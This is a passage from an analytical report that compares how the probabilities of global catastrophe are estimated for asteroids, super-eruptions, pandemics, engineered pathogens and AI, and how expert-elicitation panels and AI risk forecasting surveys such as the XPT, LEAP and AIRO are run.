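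The estimated probability of an asteroid catastrophe depends heavily on how large an asteroid is assumed to be needed to cause one. A passage in the National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) disputes an estimate that asteroids kill an average of 91 people a year. About half of those deaths come from rare global catastrophes, and the estimate assumes that these can be caused by asteroids much smaller than 3 kilometres, the passage's best estimate of the threshold. Impacts over 1 kilometre happen about every 640,000 years, while RAND's figure for 3 kilometres was one every 10 million years. Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 kilometres therefore lowers the estimated rate of catastrophes by a factor of about 16, regardless of how many people each one would starve.

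*Uncertain Human Consequences in Asteroid Risk Analysis and the Global Catastrophe Threshold* (Baum, 2018) concludes that asteroid risk is not well understood, even though it is probably the best understood of the global catastrophic risks. Most studies concentrate on the physical and environmental effects, and some consequences are missing altogether, such as a nuclear war started by a government that mistakes an asteroid explosion for an attack. Baum is right that the number of deaths is very uncertain, but large impacts are so rare that the risk is low even under pessimistic assumptions. If every impact by an asteroid over 1 kilometre across killed a tenth of humanity, the risk from undiscovered asteroids would be only about 0.0006% by 2100.

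### Supervolcanoes

Volcanologists estimate the probability of future eruptions by counting past ones. Brown, Crosweller and colleagues describe the main database for large explosive eruptions, which has 1,883 records from the Quaternary, the past 2.6 million years. They warn that the database is incomplete and biased.

Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, used 1,379 eruption records from the past 100,000 years. They measured size by magnitude, which rises by one each time the erupted mass increases tenfold. A super-eruption has a magnitude of at least 8, which means it ejects at least a trillion tonnes of material.

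Rougier and colleagues then had to account for eruptions missing from the database. If eruptions happen at a steady rate and geologists find all of them, a running total plotted against time is a straight line. In the database, the line bends further back in time because erosion and later deposits have hidden the older evidence. They judged by eye where the line for each size of eruption starts to bend and discarded everything older. For all but the largest eruptions, this left mostly records from the past 2,000 years. For magnitudes of 7.5 and above, they kept the full 100,000 years but allowed for undiscovered eruptions.

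Finally, they fitted a smooth curve to eruptions of every size, so that the many smaller ones could help estimate the rate of the few huge ones. The average intervals between eruptions on this curve are 14 years for magnitude 5 or above, 110 years for magnitude 6, 1,200 years for magnitude 7 and 17,000 years for magnitude 8. The 95% interval for magnitude 8 runs from 5,200 to 48,000 years, which gives a probability of between 0.15% and 1.4% that such an eruption will occur by 2100.

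The curve also implies that geologists have missed most of the largest eruptions. The database contains four eruptions with magnitudes between 7.5 and 8.5 in 100,000 years, but the curve suggests there should be about 12. Rougier and colleagues admit that eight missing eruptions seems high, but think it fits the long gaps in the record.

Papale (2018), in *Global time-size distribution of volcanic eruptions on Earth*, argues that such gaps do not have to mean that eruptions are missing, because random events come in clusters with long pauses between them. Papale used the database as it stands, going back more than 2 million years for the largest eruptions, and found a rate equivalent to one every 78,000 years. That would make the probability by 2100 about 0.1%, below Rougier and colleagues' entire range.

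Papale's interval is probably too long, because it doesn't correct for eruptions hidden by erosion and burial over the past 2 million years. The 17,000-year estimate could be too short, because it assumes that super-eruptions lie on the same curve as smaller ones, which may be wrong if they have a different mechanism. Both methods treat eruptions as random and independent, so neither supports the popular idea that a super-eruption is "overdue".

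The evidence on deaths is much weaker. The largest recorded eruption of the past 100,000 years was Toba, in Indonesia, which erupted about 73,000 years ago with a magnitude of 9.1. Archaeologists have found signs that people in southern Africa lived through it without obvious difficulty. But those people were foragers, so we can infer little from their survival about billions of people who depend on grain harvests and trade. Tambora erupted in 1815, when much of the world depended on farming, but it was much smaller than a super-eruption. It killed tens of thousands of people near the volcano and caused famines elsewhere, though the total was far below a tenth of humanity.

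Samotsvety's estimates of volcanic deaths show how much the results can change with the method. The forecasters first guessed how many eruptions in the past 2,000 years would kill a million people if they happened today, and got a probability of 1.5% to 5% per decade. They then combined the frequency of large eruptions with the chances that one reaches a city, that people cannot leave in time, and that it causes wider disruption, and got 0.09% to 0.5%. They settled on 0.2% to 2%, which they describe as a judgement call. Most of the risk in the second calculation came from an assumption that a very large eruption has a 5% to 30% chance of killing a million people through disruption over a wide area. Estimating the risk of a global catastrophe requires a similar assumption for a death toll 800 times as large.

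### Natural pandemics

Pandemics that kill a million people are common enough to count, and Samotsvety found four in the past 100 years. A 4% chance each year gives a 34% chance of at least one in a decade. The forecasters adjusted this for better medicine, which lowers the risk, and for more travel and drug-resistant infections, which raise it. Their estimates ranged from 10% to 30%, and the pooled estimate was 22%.

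Very few epidemics have killed a tenth of humanity within five years. The fourteenth-century Black Death probably did, and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian may have. If such epidemics occur at a constant rate, one or two in 2,000 years implies a 4% to 7% probability of another by 2100. But antibiotics can now cure plague. An analyst who thinks modern medicine has made such epidemics a hundred times rarer would put the probability at 0.04% to 0.07%. Analysts can't determine from the medieval record which estimate is right.

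The alternative is to fit a curve to epidemics of all sizes and extend it. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) found that researchers use different curves for this, and the choice greatly affects the estimate. Suppose the record shows a 3% yearly chance of at least 1 million deaths and a 1% chance of at least 10 million (both numbers are invented). A power law and an exponential curve can both fit these two points exactly. On the power law, every tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by three, so the chance of at least a billion deaths is 0.11% a year. On the exponential curve, every additional 9 million deaths divides the probability by three, so the chance of at least a billion deaths is effectively zero.

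Most recent work favours heavy-tailed curves, which are closer to the power law. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) measured epidemics since 1600 by their yearly deaths as a share of world population. They fitted the same family of curves that Rougier and colleagues used for volcanoes, and found that the probability falls only slowly as epidemics get deadlier. They estimated the yearly chance of a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 at about 2%. The yearly chance of one like the 1918 influenza varied between 0.3% and 1.9% over the centuries they studied.

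Catastrophe models, which insurers also use for storms and earthquakes, estimate the probability of a pandemic by simulation. The modeller simulates many thousands of years in which diseases jump from animals to people, spread along travel routes and meet a public health response, and then counts the disasters. *The Next Pandemic Could Come Soon and Be Deadlier* (Smitham and Glassman, 2021) reports results from one such model, in which the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 is 2.5% to 3.3%. The agreement with Marani and colleagues is encouraging, but it applies only to pandemics on the scale of COVID-19, which killed well under 1% of humanity.

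The rate may also be rising. Marani and colleagues estimate that the yearly probability of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades, as people disturb more habitats and catch more diseases from animals. If a 2% yearly probability tripled immediately, the probability of at least one such pandemic by 2100 would rise from 78% to 99%. Better vaccines could lower the rate. Estimating pandemic risk over the next century therefore requires a forecast of human behaviour, whereas the asteroid rate will stay almost unchanged.

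### Engineered pathogens

Engineered pathogens have no comparable record. Laboratory accidents and biological attacks have happened, but none is known to have released an engineered pathogen that killed millions. Researchers therefore estimate the probability of each step separately. For accidents, they multiply the chance that a laboratory worker catches a modified virus by the chance that the infection gets out and starts a pandemic. Beard and colleagues report that Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate differed from Fouchier's by a factor of more than 10 million, although both applied this simple model to the same influenza research.

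The probability of a deliberate attack is even harder to estimate, because it depends on what people want as well as what they can do. One of Samotsvety's forecasters built a base rate that seems to draw partly on the siege of Caffa in 1346, when the attackers used the bodies of plague victims as weapons. Some people have speculated that this helped bring the Black Death to Europe. The resulting average was about 1.5% per decade for an attack that kills a million people in a year, close to the group's pooled 2.2%. But a rate based partly on a medieval siege is a poor guide to the attacks that modern laboratories could make possible.

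The risk from engineered pathogens is harder to estimate than the risk from natural hazards, but easier than the risk from AI. Past frequencies are of little help because the danger, like that from AI, depends on technology that is still improving and on the choices of a few people. However, natural diseases provide evidence about how pathogens spread and kill, which constrains estimates of severity in a way that isn't possible for AI.

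### What humanity's survival rules out

Analysts can also estimate an upper limit on all natural extinction risks together, including any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, started from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly probability of natural extinction is μ and stays constant, the probability of surviving that long is:

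(1 − μ)^200,000

If the annual extinction rate μ were 1 in 14,000, the chance of humanity surviving as long as it has would be less than one in a million, so a rate that high is almost impossible to reconcile with our survival. If μ were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be 10%, so a higher rate is possible but would mean humanity has been lucky. The genus *Homo* has survived for about 2 million years, and applying the same 10% test to that period gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or less than a 0.01% chance of extinction by 2100.

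One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. Even if 999 out of 1,000 human-like species died out early, the surviving species would see an unbroken record and might conclude that it had always been safe. Beard and colleagues cite David Manheim, who found that this anthropic shadow is a serious source of uncertainty for natural pandemics.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the effect guarantees a record of survival, but not a long one. If extinction were likely within any 14,000 years, most people who ever asked about their risk would belong to young species with a record of perhaps 10,000 or 20,000 years. A record of 200,000 years would still be surprising, unless a species takes about that long to produce anyone who can ask. The team modelled the bias and concluded that it was unlikely to change their limits much. They also checked the limits against other mammals,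 whose extinction would not have stopped people from studying them. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which fits the lower rates.

For asteroids, the Moon offers a simpler way to check whether Earth has merely been lucky, because impacts there leave craters without killing observers. *NEOMOD 3* uses its asteroid counts to predict how many lunar craters of each size should form, and the prediction falls roughly between two published estimates based on actual craters. If Earth had merely been lucky, the Moon should have many more large craters than the asteroid counts predict.

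The survival limit is a useful check on extrapolation. Duke University, announcing a study by Marani and colleagues, said that a pandemic capable of ending all human life was statistically likely within 12,000 years. At a constant rate of 1 in 12,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be about 1 in 17 million. Either the curve does not extend that far or the danger is much greater now than it was for small, scattered groups of foragers, and probably both are true to some extent.

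However, the limit covers only extinction. Humanity survived the Black Death, so its long survival is compatible with many catastrophes that each killed a tenth of the people alive.

It also covers only dangers that people faced throughout the record, which excludes AI. Applying the same test to AI would mean replacing the 200,000 years with the time people have lived with capable AI systems, which is four years if counted from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Even with a 44% yearly risk of extinction, people would have a 10% chance of surviving that long. The test would therefore barely narrow the range of plausible yearly risks from AI, even if the risk were constant.

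The table lists the evidence for each hazard. Its yearly rates are for the events named, not for the death of a tenth of humanity.

| Hazard | Length of record | Yearly rate of the event | Evidence on severity | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid over 1 km | Decades of surveys, plus lunar craters | 1 in 640,000; about 1 in 12 million counting only undiscovered asteroids | Blast models and climate simulations | The size that causes a global catastrophe, and deaths from famine |
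| Super-eruption | 100,000 years, or 2 million with larger gaps | 1 in 17,000 (95% interval 1 in 5,200 to 1 in 48,000); 1 in 78,000 according to Papale | Smaller historical eruptions; Toba | How many eruptions are missing, and nearly everything about deaths |
| Natural pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 | About 400 years of usable data | 2% to 3.3% | Many smaller epidemics and a few great plagues | The shape of the tail, and the effects of medicine, travel and farming |
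| Engineered pandemic | Decades, with no event on this scale | No agreed rate; estimates for one type of accident differ more than 10 million-fold | Natural diseases, as a partial guide | Who would release a pathogen, how often, and how much worse it could be |
| AI catastrophe | None | None that anyone can count | Small incidents only | Every step |

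## How expert panels on natural hazards are run

Scientists who study volcanoes, earthquakes and ice sheets also have to fill gaps in the record with judgement, and over several decades they have developed formal ways of collecting it. *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (Coppersmith and Perman, 1996) describes one of the most thorough panels. The US government wanted to bury highly radioactive waste under the mountain, and ten earth scientists took part in an 18-month study of the chance that magma would reach the waste.

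### The procedure

Organisers begin by choosing experts and asking them to declare their interests. For the Yucca Mountain panel, they asked 22 earth scientists for nominations, considered more than 70 people and invited 17. Ten accepted, four had no time, and three declined because of possible conflicts of interest. The organisers wanted a mixture of specialisms and employers, including people who had worked in the area and people who had not. Experts from a single laboratory will probably make the same mistakes, and their agreement makes those mistakes look well supported.

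The organisers then give every expert the same evidence, since experts may otherwise disagree only because they have read different papers. The Yucca Mountain panel received maps, publications and some unpublished data, and went on two field trips. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that the evidence file must not contain the answers to the calibration questions.

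The organisers then hold a dry run, in which one or two specialists try out the questions, point out ambiguities and estimate how long the answers will take. The Yucca Mountain organisers spent a day interviewing a member of their own team. Without this step, two experts may seem to disagree only because they understood a question differently.

Many experts know their subject well but have never had to express their doubts as numbers, so they need some training in probability. Hanea and Nane imagine an expert who has to estimate how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. If the expert's best guess is one, they may give zero as the 5th percentile, meaning the value that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below. But that implies a 5% chance that a negative number of reefs will become diseased.

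Some experts are reluctant to consider the event. Beard and colleagues describe how David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they doubted it could ever happen. He asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what such a disease would have to be like. After that, only one still called it impossible. However, an interviewer who argues that an event could happen may push the experts' estimates up.

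Each expert then answers privately, so that the most senior or confident person doesn't influence everyone else's first answer. Experts usually give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, because a single best guess wouldn't show how unsure they are. Suppose the question is the length of a dike, a sheet of magma that has pushed through a crack in the rock. An expert who answers 1, 4 and 15 kilometres sees a 5% chance that it is shorter than 1 kilometre, an even chance that it is shorter than 4, and a 5% chance that it is longer than 15.

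Experts discuss their estimates afterwards to find errors and learn about evidence they missed. The Yucca Mountain experts presented their conclusions to one another, and the organisers told them which of their assumptions affected the results most. They could then revise their estimates. Discussion can also do harm, because some people go along with the group and others move towards more extreme positions. Making the final revisions private reduces the pressure to conform.

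The analyst combines the revised estimates by a rule that everyone has accepted in advance, so that the analyst cannot pick a rule after seeing the answers because it gives a convenient result. The Yucca Mountain organisers planned from the start to give the experts equal weight.

Finally, the organisers publish the questions, answers and reasons so that outsiders can look for mistakes. Each Yucca Mountain expert signed a written summary of their reasoning, and the report gives each expert's result by name. An earlier government-sponsored study of earthquakes at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States had recorded its experts' numbers but not their reasons.

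### Five protocols

Most protocols share many of these steps, but they differ in how much the experts interact and in how their answers become one.

| Protocol | How experts interact | How their answers are combined |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | In writing, over several rounds, with anonymous summaries of answers and reasons | Usually the median of the last round |
| IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) | Private estimates, open discussion, then new private estimates | Usually a simple average |
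| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | Private estimates, then a discussion led by a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution |
| Cooke's classical model | Mainly individual interviews, sometimes with a workshop | Weights based on calibration questions |
| SSHAC (Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee) | Repeated workshops and structured debate | An integrator builds one distribution, often with equal weights |

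Delphi, which RAND developed in the 1950s, suits a large or widely scattered panel. Its answers are anonymous, so it also helps when junior experts might hesitate to contradict senior ones. But experts cannot question each other directly, and the pressure to converge can hide disagreement. IDEA is better when experts need to argue about the evidence but don't need to agree.

In SHELF, a facilitator asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. The protocol works well when a decision-maker needs one agreed distribution for each of a few important quantities and a small panel can meet with a skilled facilitator. A forceful member can skew the result more than in the other protocols, because no formula ensures that minority views count.

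The classical model is a good choice when a field has plenty of relevant calibration questions. According to Hanea and Nane, equal weighting often produces about as good a best guess, but performance weighting expresses uncertainty better.

SSHAC is named after a committee that published its guidance in 1995, after different ways of consulting experts produced different estimates of earthquake hazard. The guidance separates proponents, who argue for one theory, from evaluators, who must weigh them all. The goal is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of interpretations that the wider technical community would reach if it studied the same evidence. The guidance sets out four levels of study, and the most elaborate is worth its cost only for a decision as important and contested as the site of a nuclear facility. The Yucca Mountain panel followed this guidance closely.

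### Yucca Mountain

The target question was how often magma would enter the repository, expressed as a yearly frequency for the next 10,000 years. The experts could all start from the same simple model. If there have been N volcanic events in T years across an area A, and the repository is a target of area a, the yearly frequency of a hit is roughly:

frequency ≈ (N / T) × (a / A)

For example, using invented numbers, six events in 1 million years across 3,000 square kilometres would give a probability of 1.2 in 100 million a year for a target of 6 square kilometres. But the experts had to decide how many separate eruptions each old volcano represented, how far back to count, where the volcanic zone ended and how far dikes could reach.

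They expressed such doubts with a logic tree, a diagram that branches wherever more than one choice is plausible, with a weight on each branch. Suppose an expert gives 60% weight to the calculation above and 40% to one based on 15 events in the past 5 million years. The second calculation gives 0.6 in 100 million, so the weighted average is 0.96 in 100 million, or about 1 in 104 million.

*The impact of new data on an expert elicitation of the probability* (2008) gives the real panel's mean estimate as 1.7 in 100 million a year, or about 1 in 60 million. Over 10,000 years, that is about 1 in 6,000. *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada* reports that the distribution ran from about 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10 billion a year. The U.S. Department of Energy told the public there was a 99.9999984% chance each year that no volcanic event would disrupt the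 repository. That figure looks far more precise than an estimate with a range spanning a factor of 1,000.

Nobody can check such a small probability by waiting, but researchers could test it against other evidence. Some researchers had claimed that the frequency could be as high as 1 in a million a year. In 2004, geologists examined this claim and found that any frequency above about 1 in 5 million a year was inconsistent with the lack of known dikes at the planned repository site. The panel's whole range was below that limit.

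A magnetic survey completed in 1999 suggested there might be more buried volcanoes than the first panel had allowed for, so the organisers convened a new panel in 2004. Drilling and dating then showed that most of the buried volcanic rock was more than 5 million years old, and that the youngest buried volcanoes were 20 to 25 kilometres to the south. The new panel's 5th and 95th percentiles were about 6 in 10 billion and 1 in 10 million. Its distribution was wider than the first panel's, with a slightly higher mean and a slightly lower median.

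The mean barely moved after a decade of new research, which is reassuring. But both panels followed a similar procedure and estimated the same few quantities, so they could have made the same mistakes. When asked, the first panel said its views fairly represented those of the wider scientific community, but this is weak evidence because the experts were judging themselves.

### Montserrat

On the Caribbean island of Montserrat, expert panels made forecasts that they could check within months. The Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995, killed 19 people in June 1997 and destroyed Plymouth, the capital. Scientists advising the authorities used the classical model to combine their judgements, and the island's volcano observatory was still using it almost two decades later, according to *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016).

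The panels estimated the probability that, over the coming months or year, the lava dome would collapse, a large explosion would occur, or hot flows would reach an inhabited area. Analysts combined these probabilities with the number of people in each zone to estimate the risk of death, and officials used the results to decide where people could live and work.

Geoff Wadge and Willy Aspinall, who both took part, later compared the forecasts with what the volcano did and found that most of the forecasts they scored were better than an uninformed guess. This is stronger evidence than anything available for Yucca Mountain, because it compares forecasts with events. But it applies only to forecasts about a year ahead, made by scientists who were monitoring an active volcano and regularly found out whether they had been right.

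### Ice sheets

Jonathan Bamber and Aspinall used the classical model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100 and 2200. They asked some experts the same question two years apart, without letting them look up their first answers. A stable answer could indicate real knowledge, but Beard and colleagues point out that an expert whose answer changed may have been guessing both times, or may have learned something in between.

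Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal criticised the study in 2015, saying that the weights depended partly on how the experts rated their own expertise. They proposed a "consensus distribution" that would account for how much the experts agreed. Bamber and colleagues replied that the panel collected self-ratings but never used them, and showed that the consensus distribution amounts to averaging the experts' percentiles.

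Averaging experts' percentiles can give strange results. In an example from Hanea and Nane, one expert gives percentiles of 5%, 15% and 25% for an unknown percentage, and another gives 40%, 50% and 60%. The averages are 22.5%, 32.5% and 42.5%. Most of this pooled range lies between 25% and 40%, where each expert thinks there is at most a 5% chance that the answer lies. Averaging their probabilities instead would keep most of the probability in the two ranges the experts gave.

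Bamber and colleagues tested the averaged percentiles on calibration questions from 33 panels, and the ranges were poorly calibrated in 18 of them by the usual 5% standard. Cooke invented the rival method, so he is not a neutral judge, but the data are public and the result is a good reason to avoid averaging percentiles. The reply also gives useful advice for panels whose experts split into two camps with ranges that don't overlap. The analyst should go back to the experts, because the question may be ambiguous or the two camps may be relying on different knowledge.

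### What an AI panel lacks

The Yucca Mountain experts disagreed about dikes and the edges of volcanic zones, but they agreed that the hazard was magma entering the repository. Members of an AI panel can agree on an outcome, such as the death of a tenth of humanity, while having completely different events in mind. *What are the odds?* (2025) argues that two kinds of uncertainty affect any estimate of AI doom: experts are unsure what people's choices would lead to, and they may not have thought of every way that events could turn out.

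An AI panel also lacks a shared physical model. The volcano experts had a formula that set which quantities to estimate and how to combine them, so if two of them disagreed, a reader could check whether they had counted different eruptions or drawn different boundaries. AI experts can divide a catastrophe into steps too, but they have no equivalent theory for working out which steps are needed or how one affects the next.

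Volcanologists could learn from related events. The Yucca Mountain panel studied volcanoes in similar regions, and the scientists on Montserrat could watch the same volcano erupt repeatedly. AI experts have seen many small failures but no catastrophe. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) add in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that AI capabilities can emerge abruptly and that experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude. They conclude that governments should prepare for a wide range of scenarios instead of ranking risks by likelihood.

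These gaps make an AI panel's answers less reliable, but the procedure is still useful. A panel can train its experts, collect their estimates privately and publish a record without a physical model. Declaring interests may matter even more for AI than for volcanoes, because many of the best-informed people work for companies that build it.

### How well the methods suit existential hazards

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential hazards. They found that 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including every source on AI. They then rated ten methods on four criteria. The table shows six of the methods.

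| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions, including the classical model | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, including Delphi and IDEA | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
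| Bayesian network (a model of how causes affect each other's probabilities) | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting a large scientific model | High | High | Very low | High |

The ratings are informal judgements, and the low rating for weighted opinions is debatable. Beard and colleagues accept that the classical model has outperformed simple averaging in several studies. They rate weighted opinions low because nobody can test experts on unprecedented catastrophes, and someone who predicts next year's AI milestones well may not predict the distant future well. That is a fair reason for caution, but ordinary surveys have the same weakness and include no test of the experts at all.

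No method came out best overall. Beard and colleagues recommend using structured elicitation more widely, particularly for AI, where most estimates come from unstructured surveys.

Seth Baum found in his reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (Global Catastrophic Risk Institute), that the methods that give the best results are generally the hardest to use, which fits the table. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability. For instance, a cheap precaution that clearly reduces a risk may be worth taking whether the risk is 0.1% or 1%.

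In their rejoinder, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept that rigour trades off against ease of use, but say that researchers could easily improve on both. As a start, their original review suggests that people who publish a personal estimate could explain their reasoning and say how uncertain they are. This would take little extra effort, but few do it.

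## Existing AI risk surveys set against natural-hazard practice

Beard and colleagues complained in 2020 that most AI estimates came from unstructured surveys. Researchers have since run better ones. Some asked for written reasons, some repeated their questions over several rounds, and some asked the same people about other hazards. None of these surveys follows the whole procedure used at Yucca Mountain, and each departs from it in a different way. An analyst has to know how a survey departs from that procedure before comparing its figures with an eruption rate.

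### One panel for several hazards

In the XPT, a single panel gave separate probabilities for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters, which is the closest anyone has come to a common footing. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending just before the release of ChatGPT, so its AI figures are dated. According to Williams, the organisers recruited 89 superforecasters with the forecasting company Good Judgment, and found 80 experts through advertisements, university departments and organisations that work on existential risk.

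The XPT's participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's forecasts and arguments. They could revise their answers at every stage. Teams also wrote up the best argument for their median forecast, the case for higher and lower ones, and the points on which members still disagreed. This process resembles the IDEA protocol, but the participants had 59 questions to divide among themselves over about five months, whereas the Yucca Mountain panel spent 18 months on one.

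Forecasts about distant events could not be checked in time to reward the best forecasters, so the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted what other skilled forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. It is meant to encourage participants to look for the best-supported answer, because they would expect a careful forecaster to give it, but they may also predict a popular mistake. The superforecasters who did best on this measure put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole.

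The superforecasters' median probabilities of a global catastrophe by 2100 were:

| Cause | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% |
| AI | 2.13% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% |
| Other natural causes, such as asteroids and eruptions | 0.05% |

The AI experts gave a 12% chance of AI catastrophe, nearly six times the superforecasters' figure. Their median for extinction by AI was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Readers often see only one of these medians. For example, Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the XPT estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI, but don't mention that the superforecasters, who were more than half of the participants, gave about an eighth of that.

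The 0.05% for natural causes is plausible because it is close to the earlier illustrative 0.04% for super-eruptions, and undiscovered asteroids add almost nothing. Even if every super-eruption killed a tenth of humanity, the figure would be 0.43%, about a fifth of what the superforecasters gave for AI. Someone who accepts their AI forecast can therefore be fairly confident that AI ranks above super-eruptions and asteroids, but the physical record provides no basis for judging the forecast itself.

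The comparison between AI and pandemics is much less reliable, because the organisers asked about pathogens in a different way. They worried that discussing how a pathogen could kill hundreds of millions of people might produce dangerous ideas, so they kept those questions out of the main tournament. Participants answered them in short surveys before and after it, without giving reasons, so the 1.8% estimate for pathogens did not follow months of argument, as the 2.13% for AI did. The figures are so close that this difference in method could easily explain why the AI figure is higher.

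Many people also dropped out between surveys. Williams reports that 89 superforecasters and 14 biorisk experts completed the first, but only 73 superforecasters and seven biorisk experts completed the second. Eight of the original 14 biorisk experts were graduate students. The biorisk experts' median probability of extinction from pathogens, 1.01%, was more than 80 times the superforecasters' 0.012%, but a median of seven answers can change a lot if one person leaves.

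The XPT also shows that people may not prioritise risks in order of probability. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters had given nuclear war a higher probability. The superforecasters may have thought that AI safety was short of money. When asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world that spent nothing on any of the risks, they gave the most to nuclear war.

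For RAND's 2024 assessment, Willis and colleagues reviewed the research on six hazards, without using a forecasting panel, and described each hazard's likely consequences under the same headings. They had no rate for AI comparable to those for asteroids and super-eruptions, so the assessment gives officials dividing a budget no estimate of how much more likely one catastrophe is than another.

### Forecasts to 2030, 2050 and 2100

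For LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to the same panel every few months. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked for the probability of a global catastrophe caused directly by AI and of one from any cause. It also asked forecasters to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at cognitive and physical tasks.

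In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models the same sort of question. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of forecasts that the models update weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The four models at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, and the headline figure is the median of their answers.

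The XPT, LEAP and AIRO all use the 10% threshold, so their figures can go in one table. All of them are medians.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, XPT superforecasters (2022) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, LEAP experts (2026) | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| The same, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
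| AI catastrophe, AIRO (2026) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any catastrophe, LEAP experts (2026) | – | 4.2% | 10% |
| Any catastrophe, AIRO (2026) | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

LEAP's experts put the probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%, whereas the XPT's AI experts had put it at 12% four years earlier. The drop is surprising given how much AI advanced in between, but it is poor evidence that experts have become less worried, because the most likely explanation is that the two panels contain different people. The XPT's organisers recruited partly through groups that study existential risk, and 42% of their experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI.

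LEAP allows a comparison of AI with all other dangers combined. The institute divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of any catastrophe by 2100. The median share was 67% under rapid AI progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. Under rapid progress, the median probabilities were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, which leaves about 5% for everything else. Under slow progress, the median for AI was 2%, and a 30% share implies a total of about 6.7%, which again leaves about 5%. Subtracting medians is a rough method, but it suggests that the panel expects faster AI progress to raise the total risk without greatly changing the risk from other sources.

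Asteroids and super-eruptions can account for very little of that 5%. Nearly all of it must come from nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers that people create or make worse. The questions did not separate these dangers, so we cannot tell from LEAP's figures whether its experts fear AI more than an engineered pandemic.

AIRO's figures are higher than those of LEAP's experts at every date, and three times as high by 2050. The models also differ from one another. In its account of the launch, the Forecasting Research Institute reports forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), on either side of the human experts' 2%. The forecast risk rises quickly, from only a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe in the first 12 months to an average of about 0.14% for each year from then to 2030, as implied by the models' 2030 figure. That is some 14 times as high.

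AIRO's organisers also asked how the forecasts depend on progress. Each model predicted the best score any AI would achieve on a general index of capabilities in March 2027, and then assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own prediction. Under that assumption, the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. This is consistent with the twelvefold difference between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, because six months of faster progress than expected is a far smaller change than the gap between an assistant and a machine that outperforms the best humans.

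The best argument for taking AIRO seriously is that an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. This shows that a model can gather evidence about current events and turn it into sensible probabilities. But the test can only score questions that have been settled, and those have mostly been about the near future. A forecaster can do well on them without knowing whether 0.5% or 5% is the better estimate for an event in 2050 that has never happened. Superforecasters have not shown that they can make such estimates accurately either, so the same doubt applies to a model that matches them.

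A volcanologist would also object to the make-up of AIRO's panel. The organisers take the four highest-scoring models, with no more than one from each model family, but at launch two of the four came from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. The Yucca Mountain organisers deliberately chose panellists from different employers. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in how dangerous people think AI is, though that doesn't show that either has influenced the forecasts. Because the models search the web, they can find LEAP's results, so agreement between the two projects would not be independent evidence. The institute presents automated forecasts as a supplement to human ones, which seems right.

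### Much lower thresholds

The highest percentages in recent surveys come from questions about smaller disasters. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. The experts divided their probabilities among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030.

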